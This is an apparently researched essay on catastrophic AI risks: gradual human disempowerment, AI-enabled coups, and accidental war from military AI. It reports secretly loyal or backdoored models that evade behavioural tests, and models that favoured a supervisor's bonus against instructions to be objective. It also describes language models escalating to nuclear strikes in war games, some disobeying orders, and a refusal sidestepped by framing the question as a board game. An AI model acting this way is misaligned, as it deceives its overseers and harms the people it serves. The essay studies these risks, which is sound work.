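Culture here means beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as something that evolves, with ideas competing to spread and last. Many ideas spread because they are useful, such as recipes, money and ways of settling disputes, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. But harmful ideas have always needed people to believe and repeat them, and a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become.

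AI systems can produce stories and songs, choose who sees them, and increasingly act as their audience. An idea could then spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. The paper's example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in unrelated models. Sydney is a modest example, since it did little harm and people did much of the early spreading.

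AI systems could test enormous numbers of messages and keep the most addictive or divisive ones, so new kinds of manipulation might appear faster than people can learn to deal with them. People did eventually learn to deal with mass spam emails, but it took them years.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists are doing remarkable work, and modern technology helps them share it widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole might flourish in the same limited way. People would get their news, advice and much of their companionship from AI systems, which isn't obviously bad, but they would be less able to steer what their society believed and valued.

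Absolute disempowerment would go much further. Most culture might pass between AI systems in forms no human could follow. Or AI systems might preserve an ideology so hostile to people that no human community could have sustained it.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, thinks culture is the most dangerous of the three systems because people may not notice what they have lost. They know when they can't find work, but culture shapes what they want, so if it drifted away from anything good for them, their wants might change with it. Sahoo also expects the damage to spread, because people use the values they get from culture to decide how to run the economy and the state.

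This is plausible but hard to test, because a contented population might have lost control of its culture or might simply like it. Cultures have also always changed what people want. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. Sahoo proposes an index that would combine the diversity of AI-made culture with the human shares of cultural production, selection and conversation. It would show who was doing the cultural work, but not whether people were worse off.

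### The state

Governments need money, administrators and armed force, and they have mostly had to get all three from their own people. Even a totalitarian ruler needs police, who can refuse orders. Following the scholar Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. States had reason to build schools to get skilled workers, and to extend political rights to get motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies.

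AI could provide much of what governments now get from citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, taxes on AI profits can replace taxes on wages. Automated offices don't depend on clerks who might refuse orders they think are wrong, and automated surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. A ruler might exploit these changes deliberately, but the argument holds even if none does, because governments would adopt the same tools to save money, improve services and keep up with rival states.

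Oil-funded rentier states are the closest existing comparison. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource, so it depends less on taxes. It can use the money to keep soldiers and the elite loyal while neglecting everyone else. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Some writers predict a similar "intelligence curse", because a government that earned its money from AI would get no financial return from educating people or keeping them healthy. The effect could be stronger than with oil, since oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to guard the wells and staff the ministries.

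The record of rentier states is mixed, however. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway has done better still and shares its oil wealth widely, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

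So income that doesn't depend on citizens changes a government's incentives but doesn't determine how it will behave. Norway is an encouraging example for countries whose institutions are already strong, though its government still depends on Norwegians for nearly everything except oil. Oman is less encouraging, because AI might remove the threat of revolt that Eibl and Hertog think protects people there.

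A relatively disempowered population might be pleased with its government. Crime and petty corruption could be low, public services excellent and elections regular. But politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing laws meant. Anyone who wanted to check the answers would need another AI system. Voters would still choose who held office but have little effect on what the government did.

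In the absolute version, people can no longer understand the law without help, and the state treats human involvement as a source of delay or a security risk. It works to preserve itself and manages people as a nuisance. Kulveit and colleagues call this a new form of totalitarianism, though it might have no human rulers.

### Why one system may not rescue another

These systems can correct each other, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but they can also influence each other for the worse. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise lobby against limits on automation and pay to make it popular. More automation would then earn them more money for lobbying.

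Remedies can also shift the burden from one system to another. In the last case in the table, output is 1,000 and workers earn 30. If the government taxes AI profits and pays people another 170, their total income is 200, more than three times the original 60, which seems to solve the economic problem. But 85% of their income now comes from the state, which gets almost none of its revenue from them. Their prosperity is secure only while the government remains on their side, and it has less reason to do so because it needs their taxes much less than it used to.

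Other remedies can also ease one problem while worsening another. If the government polices AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and hear. If a country gives voters more direct power to control the government, it becomes more vulnerable to whatever manipulates voters. Limits on AI would sacrifice some of its benefits, so companies would have reason to evade them, and countries without them might grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps. They still think people can intervene, but say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

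The burden-shifting argument shows that redistribution would leave elections and courts with more to do, but not that they would fail. Many pensioners in rich democracies live largely on state payments, and politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote, even though they no longer work. But these pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, in states that still need those workers. A society in which almost everyone lived largely on state payments without working would be new. Whether elections and courts would fail in it depends on much else, including whether people had trustworthy AI systems to help them.

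### Accumulated shocks

Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis also describes slow change, in which smaller harms leave society too fragile to survive a shock. She illustrates it with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In the scenario, set in 2040, fake images and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a Western and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin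 to fail under the strain. People who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to do, and governments with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation collapses.

Most of the chain is believable. The hardest step to accept is the last, from a terrible disaster to an irreversible one. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and mentions how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. That explains how a disaster would spread, but not why the survivors would fail to rebuild, and the pandemic did not cause a permanent collapse. Her scenario is better evidence for a possible global catastrophe than for an existential one.

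Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument that AI could cause several harms that worsen one another and together lead to an existential catastrophe. He starts from a world where humans still hold power, no single country or company dominates, and AI agents don't have unlimited goals.

The harms interact mostly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can produce frustrated would-be leaders with popular support for overthrowing the existing ones. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people with private clinics and gated communities notice less of what is going wrong and have less reason to fix it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. A country that could handle either a wave of cyberattacks or a wave of unemployment might not manage both at once.

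Bales deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. He sets aside the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers, or that an early accident will lead to useful regulation. He therefore gives reasons to take the danger seriously, but doesn't show, or claim to show, that it is likely.

His polycrisis might also leave a few people with extreme power instead of ending in collapse, or make it easier for AI systems to take over a society too weak and divided to resist. Or it might lead to what he calls "systemic control loss", in which competing AI systems make the important decisions and no human is in charge. That is very close to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a series of crises could be one way to reach gradual disempowerment.

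Humans could gradually lose control in more than one way. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with blackouts, war and ruin, whereas the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen in a rich and orderly country where nothing broke down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats the two accounts as versions of the same gradual scenario because both assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption, but they would need different safeguards. Stronger power grids and emergency reserves would help to prevent Kasirzadeh's scenario, but they wouldn't restore people's influence and might even make an automated economy harder to stop. Disempowerment would also be harder to notice than a blackout across three continents, because incomes and public services could improve every year while people's say over their future dwindled.

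## The case that AI could help a few people seize total power

A state can gradually stop serving its citizens without anyone planning it, but a few people could also use AI to seize power deliberately. Even totalitarian rulers have always needed soldiers, police, officials and workers to obey them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove this need, allowing a small group or even one person to take over a country, including an established democracy.

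The argument concerns AI systems much more capable than those of April 2025, when it was made. These systems would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could run robots that do the work of soldiers and labourers. The argument doesn't depend on AI escaping human control.

### Why refusal matters

Between 1950 and 2010 there were over 200 successful coups. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept the rest of the army out of it. Even attempted coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites work by the political scientist Milan Svolik on why rulers both need and fear their armed forces. Many rulers divide those forces so that no single force can seize power.

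Refusing an order can matter even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. But the resignations showed the public what Nixon was doing, and he left office ten months later.

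AI could replace each of the groups that might refuse:

- Autonomous drones and robots could do the work of soldiers. They would fire on a crowd unless someone had designed them not to.
- Cameras, facial recognition and software that reads messages could do much of what police and informers do.
- AI systems could take over from officials, and they wouldn't resign or talk to journalists. They could also do more than officials can. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce every minor rule against his opponents.
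- Machines could keep power stations and factories running through a general strike.

A ruler could eventually replace his own supporters as well, whom dictators normally have to reward.

Seizing power would take much less automation than keeping it without human help. A partly automated army might be enough for a coup, since some coups have needed only a few battalions. But the new ruler would still depend on engineers, farmers and foreign suppliers until machines could do their work, and people could bring him down during that time.

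### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Some AI systems might be openly loyal to whoever leads an institution. A president could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable because he already commands the army. Their designers would then have to decide what the robots should do if he gave an illegal order. That is difficult because authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. Forethought doesn't expect blind loyalty by default, since military and government systems would get close scrutiny. But it thinks a determined leader might obtain such loyalty, especially if the threat of war hurried everyone.

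Some evidence suggests that current AI models tend to favour the people they report to. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models from different companies whether a fictional firm should cut its spending on research or marketing. Cutting would raise current profits but reduce later ones. The firm's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if it met its profit target, which it was about to miss in some trials and meet in others. The researchers told some models that they reported to the chief executive and others that they reported to the board or an outside auditor, but instructed all the models to be objective.

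When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting about 8% more of the budget, while those reporting to the auditor recommended cutting about 4% more. This difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Three of the eight models showed no clear response to the bonus, and newer models might behave differently. A follow-up with four models found a clearer difference, with recommended cuts rising by 12% when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and by 4% when it belonged to another executive. Helping a boss get a bonus is very different from helping him overthrow a government, but nobody had asked the models to favour him.

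An AI system could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve its owner while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at a leading AI company. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a secret loyalty might pass from one generation to the next until it reached systems that an army bought. Even careful testing by the army might not reveal it.

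Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties can escape tests that examine only a model's behavior. They also describe a deployed model that consulted one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The discovery of this behavior is mildly reassuring, but undetected loyalties would not appear in the evidence. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post introducing the paper, AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting, so a secret loyalty would be more useful to someone plotting to seize power than it was a few years ago.

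Even if armies never bought autonomous weapons, a few people might gain exclusive access to the strongest AI. Rising costs could leave only one or two companies able to build it, or a government might merge the companies for security. The first company to automate AI research could also pull far ahead of the others. Inside that company, executives might keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves, and there would be fewer employees to notice or object. Forethought worries that such a group could develop weapons in secret, hack into military systems or get much better political advice than anyone else. It could also plant hidden loyalties in AI systems that outsiders, with weaker AI, couldn't detect.

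Exclusive access seems the most important of these three dangers to prevent. If several independent groups had equally good AI, they could check each other's systems for hidden loyalties and would have a fair chance of stopping a leader whose machines obeyed only him.

### Coups, erosion from within and outgrowing the world

In a coup, plotters seize power by force or the threat of force, often within days. In erosion from within, or "backsliding", a leader already in office gradually removes the checks on his power, for example by taking control of courts and electoral commissions. In extreme cases, he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that democracies now erode this way more often than they fall to classic coups.

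AI could help a leader erode democracy before it could help much with an automated coup. A president could use loyal AI systems in government offices to watch his opponents, prosecute them selectively or flood voters with persuasive messages. Such systems are easier to build than robot soldiers and attract less alarm. Each step may also look legal, so soldiers and officials might never get an order they felt bound to refuse.

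A third route needs no seizure of power at all. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, published by a nonprofit that advises people on careers, describes how a country or company with a lead in AI could "outgrow the world" by becoming richer than everybody else combined. Suppose a country begins with a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After *t* years, its output divided by everyone else's is:

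(1/3) × (1.30 / 1.03)^*t*

The country produces more than all others combined in the fifth year, and 99% of the world total after about 25 years. The growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that a country could dominate the world economy without making anyone else poorer.

The country would have to stay ahead for all that time, though, while other countries tried to buy, copy or steal its technology. Even with half of world output, it couldn't simply give orders to neighbours with nuclear weapons. If it remained a democracy, its citizens would still have a say. Outgrowing the world would lead to rule by a few only if a few people already controlled the country or later took it over.

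### From one country to the world

No single government makes all of the world's important decisions, so a successful coup would normally leave most of humanity beyond the new ruler's reach. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that earlier conquerors also ruled only part of the world: the Mongols ruled about 30% of its people, and the British Empire covered about a quarter of its land and population.

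The danger is greatest if the coup happens in the country that leads in AI, which Forethought takes to be the United States now and possibly China later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that whoever built superintelligence first could use it to stop every other AI programme by force, making a lead of perhaps a few months permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a country or company could also make a temporary lead permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody yet exploits. These might include the resources of outer space, if whoever got there first could defend them.

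A ruler might gain power over other states without fighting. He could threaten them until they adopted his policies or gave up control of critical systems, or he could take over an international body to which governments had already given strong powers.

80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a regime that entrenches itself in one great power and oppresses the people there indefinitely. Such a regime would be terrible for its subjects and could influence much of what happened elsewhere. But people in other countries could still build good societies, so this wouldn't clearly be an existential catastrophe.

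### What existing regimes show

The available evidence concerns regimes that use much weaker AI and still depend on people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines why local governments in China bought facial-recognition AI and whether it helped them prevent unrest. It matches 9,267 protests, political demands and threats, drawn from news reports between 2014 and 2020, with a database of about three million government contracts.

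Police and other security agencies in China bought more AI in the three months after local unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest that they could predict from local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in the country. The estimated effect was then larger, at around 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

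It was harder to tell whether the AI reduced unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that tends to bring unrest, and found that it led to less unrest where security agencies had already bought more AI. Facial-recognition systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

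The contracts also helped the AI industry by paying for better AI, which could then make repression easier. Two years after its first security contract following unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

These results are fairly convincing for what they cover. News reports capture unrest imperfectly in a country that controls its press, but the researchers found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how politically sensitive they are. The researchers don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

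Two newer sources reach similar conclusions but are less specific. The review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) cites work from 2023 to 2025 suggesting that AI may increase surveillance and concentrate power, and reports that armed forces already use it for surveillance and targeting. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites earlier studies in which digital surveillance and control of information help rulers suppress opposition. Neither source measures how much the latest AI has strengthened a particular regime.

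So there is decent evidence that AI can help an existing government prevent local protests with fewer officers on patrol. But the Chinese police kept hiring people, so the study doesn't show that a government can do without them. We also can't tell from the study whether AI would protect a leader from his own generals. And because China has powerful foreign rivals, we can learn very little from its example about a regime that governed the whole world.

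### Could other people stop it?

Opponents of a coup would have AI too. Legislators could use it to examine government contracts, journalists to find abuses, and armies to protect their systems against hackers. Designers could also build robots to refuse illegal orders, and a robot that did so reliably would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might not become powerful enough to give anyone a large advantage, and that competition between companies might make good systems widely available.

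This objection is strong if access to AI stays fairly equal, but much weaker if one group's systems are far better than everyone else's, because that group's opponents may not understand what it is doing until too late. A leader could also remove safeguards on his way to absolute power. Forethought accepts this but still thinks safeguards would help, partly because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

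Other countries would also have strong reasons to resist. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, and NATO members spent almost $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023. Partly because it expects such resistance, 80,000 Hours estimates, in what it calls a rough calculation, that a dictator able to try for permanent rule would have only a 5% chance of succeeding, and that the overall risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century is below 1%. But rivals also have to notice the danger in time to act. It is harder to tell how good another country's secret AI systems are than to count its soldiers, and a country that was outgrowing the rest of the world might never do anything that looked like an attack.

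Dictators also tend to be badly informed, because their subordinates hide bad news and their subjects hide what they think. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news reports of local unrest help China's central government learn things that local officials know but it doesn't. AI might not solve this problem. People who know that software reads their messages will write loyal ones, and a system that learns from those messages will overestimate how content people are. AI advisers might also flatter the ruler. In the experiment by So and Imas, the models that favoured the chief executive's bonus did so at his company's expense.

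On the other hand, a ruler with enough cameras and payment records can see where people go and whom they meet, whatever they say. He may not need to know what they think if they can't act on it. Misjudgements are most dangerous to him while he still has rivals who can exploit them, so this objection gives more reason to doubt that he would gain total power than to expect that he would later lose it.

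Anyone who replaced soldiers with machines would have to trust the machines and the people who built them. One reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post summarising Forethought's report, commented that a plotter who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take that power, because the plotter couldn't easily use humans to control the systems at the same time. This risk might deter only cautious plotters.

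### Undemocratic or non-benign?

Rule by a handful of people would be undemocratic, but it would still be benign if most of a good future remained possible. 80,000 Hours gives some reasons it might remain possible. AI could produce so much wealth that the rulers could make everyone rich at little cost to themselves. Dictators censor and torture people partly because they fear losing power, so a ruler nobody could threaten would have less reason to do either.

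It would be unwise to count on such a ruler to treat people well. People willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and rulers can be cruel even when they gain nothing from it. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Even a well-meaning ruler would face no consequences if he stopped caring about his subjects or found that their interests conflicted with his own.

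A kind ruler could also do lasting harm by being wrong. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. Many decent Romans saw nothing wrong with slavery, and it took later generations, who were free to disagree with them, to abolish it. A comfortable and peaceful regime could therefore still be harmful if it prevented people from ever discovering and correcting mistakes of that size. An undemocratic regime that let people criticise it, live in different ways and eventually replace it need not ruin the future.

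## The case that military AI could cause a catastrophic war by accident

War could ruin the future even if no person seeks total power and no AI system tries to gain power. Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and choose targets. AI could help start a war that no government wanted, or turn a limited war into a nuclear one. An accidental war, in this sense, can begin with a technical fault or with leaders attacking because they believe something false.

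Military AI could lead to an accidental war in four main ways. Hurried officers might trust a false warning. Automated forces might react to each other faster than people could intervene. AI might make hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, which would give an advantage to whoever struck first. Or a country might attack because it feared that a rival was about to gain AI that would give it a decisive advantage.

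### False warnings

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had picked up nothing. He was right. The satellite system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

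Petrov doubted the computers' alarm for reasons they could not take into account, but popular accounts probably go too far in crediting him with preventing a nuclear war. The computers sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it. Soviet forces would probably not have fired until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. But Soviet leaders were unusually frightened of an American attack that year, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the warning.

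AI could make such doubt rarer. People tend to defer to machines that are usually right, and this automation bias is harder to resist when they have only minutes to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could worsen people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

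Even a very accurate warning system would mostly give false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year, and that the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If AI cut false alarms to one every ten years, about 99% of alarms would still be false. An officer who believed an alarm because the system had become ten times better would almost certainly be wrong. Developers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train a system on, so they would have to rely on simulations.

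AI might still be useful for early warning. Fewer false alarms would be an improvement if officers stayed as sceptical as before. A system that quickly compared satellite and radar data might also give leaders more time to think. The danger is that officers' trust in the system would grow faster than its accuracy.

### Speed, exposed weapons and fear of a rival

Suppose two countries station armed drones around a disputed island, programmed to defend themselves. One country's drone accidentally jams the radio of a drone from the other. The second country's software treats this as the start of an attack and fires, and nearby missile batteries respond. Within minutes, both governments hear that the enemy has attacked them. Each system has followed reasonable instructions, but neither country could test its software against the other's beforehand.

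Something similar happened on the US stock market in May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped send prices plunging within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but nobody can pause a battle between two armies that way. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, calls the military version a "flash war". It would probably begin with conventional weapons, so leaders would still have to decide whether to use nuclear ones, but during a battle that none of them had ordered.

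The third danger concerns hidden weapons. A country is unlikely to launch a nuclear attack if it expects the victim to retaliate, and nuclear powers hide submarines at sea and move missiles around on land so that some would survive. AI might find them by combing through satellite images and underwater recordings. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines. If these chances are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is:

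0.9^10 ≈ 35%

If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and those chances are independent, the chance of finding all ten is about 0.1%. If the chance for each submarine is 99%, the chance of finding all ten is about 90%. An attacker would therefore need extremely good detection, because a single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. But the chances might not be independent, because one breakthrough could expose every submarine at once.

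The threatened country might act before it knew how well its rival could find its weapons. It could let lower-ranking commanders fire, or plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack, and a false alarm like Petrov's would then be far more dangerous. AI could also help to hide weapons, for example by designing better decoys, so it isn't clear whether it would help more with hiding them or finding them. But even a false belief that weapons had become easy to find could make both countries quicker to fire.

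Fear of a rival's AI could also lead to war before the AI had done anything. If the first country to build superintelligence could stop everyone else's AI programmes by force, its rivals would have reason to bomb its data centres while they still could. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage might deter countries from racing to build superintelligence, an arrangement they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Such deterrence might work, but governments would have to judge correctly how close a secret programme was to success, and agree on how much sabotage each would tolerate before fighting back. This is the least accidental of the four mechanisms, since somebody decides to attack, and it applies only if leaders believe that AI will be decisive.

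### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they start wars. In an influential early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the countries could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All the models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are now long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer ones with similar results. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and models that reasoned more were no safer.

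The best-known experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their own intended move and then secretly chose their actual one. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

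At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefields, in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games a model threatened a strategic strike, meaning a large attack on the enemy's homeland. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a drastic move short of total war, but the game escalated it under a rule that occasionally made moves more aggressive than the player had chosen, to represent mistakes and technical failures. The opponent saw the move but could not tell it was an accident.

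No model ever chose any of the eight available options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after nuclear threats or strikes. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

The rules probably account for some of this escalation. The more aggressive side usually gained territory each turn, and a large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against the other models, largely because it held back, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. Real leaders, unlike the models, would have to live with the aftermath of a nuclear exchange. No humans played, so we can't tell whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security,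 notes that his paper is more careful than most of the headlines about it.

Other experiments suggest that escalation depends heavily on the set-up. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson describe a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute. Earlier studies had led them to expect escalation, but their AI players at first avoided war and went no further than nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

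*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study with about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, also found very little nuclear use. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model exactly the same question five times, it gave the same answer each time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so a leader who asked for advice twice might get very different answers.

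The language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, which launching always won. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of its English runs but in none of its Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The models might behave differently if they thought the weapons were real.

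Few studies directly compare language models with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human participants either, but they cite a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same US-China crisis, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers.

Simulations can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike, and that its advice changes for reasons that shouldn't matter. They can't show how likely a real war is, because nobody is proposing to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, and a human adviser might reject a bad recommendation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that such games are useful for finding faults in AI advisers, but nobody should base military plans on them without strong evidence that doing so is safe. When a language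 model also decides what happens in the game, it invents both the players' moves and the world's response.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The use of AI in actual warfare provides a different kind of evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

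AI's share of the blame is much less clear. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, an American military system that uses AI to help find targets, had recommended the site. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that poor intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026), a partisan newsletter writer, summarised this under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline overstates the case, because the officials listed overreliance on AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon had not published any conclusion. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026).

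David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible, but it is not a finding of the military's investigation, whose results were still unpublished when he spoke. In July, The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed part of the investigation.

If Petraeus is right, someone approved the target without discovering that it was a school. People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps. AI could make such mistakes more common by producing targets faster than people can check them, though it could also help to catch out-of-date information. The Minab strike is decent evidence that human approval is not enough to prevent a terrible error. It is weak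 evidence that AI will start a war, because the strike happened in a war that governments had deliberately started, and it did not lead to nuclear escalation.

### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024.

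After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A treaty with inspections seems a long way off. The two leaders disagreed over international rules that same week, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

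These promises are worth having, because any serious fault in a system that could launch nuclear weapons by itself could cause a catastrophe. But "involved" could describe either a president who consults advisers for an hour or an officer who has twenty seconds to press cancel. A promise about the final decision also doesn't stop AI from producing a false warning that a president acts on, or from drawing two armies into a conventional battle. And a government can't easily check whether a rival is keeping its promise, since it would need to inspect the rival's most secret software.

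### Nuclear winter

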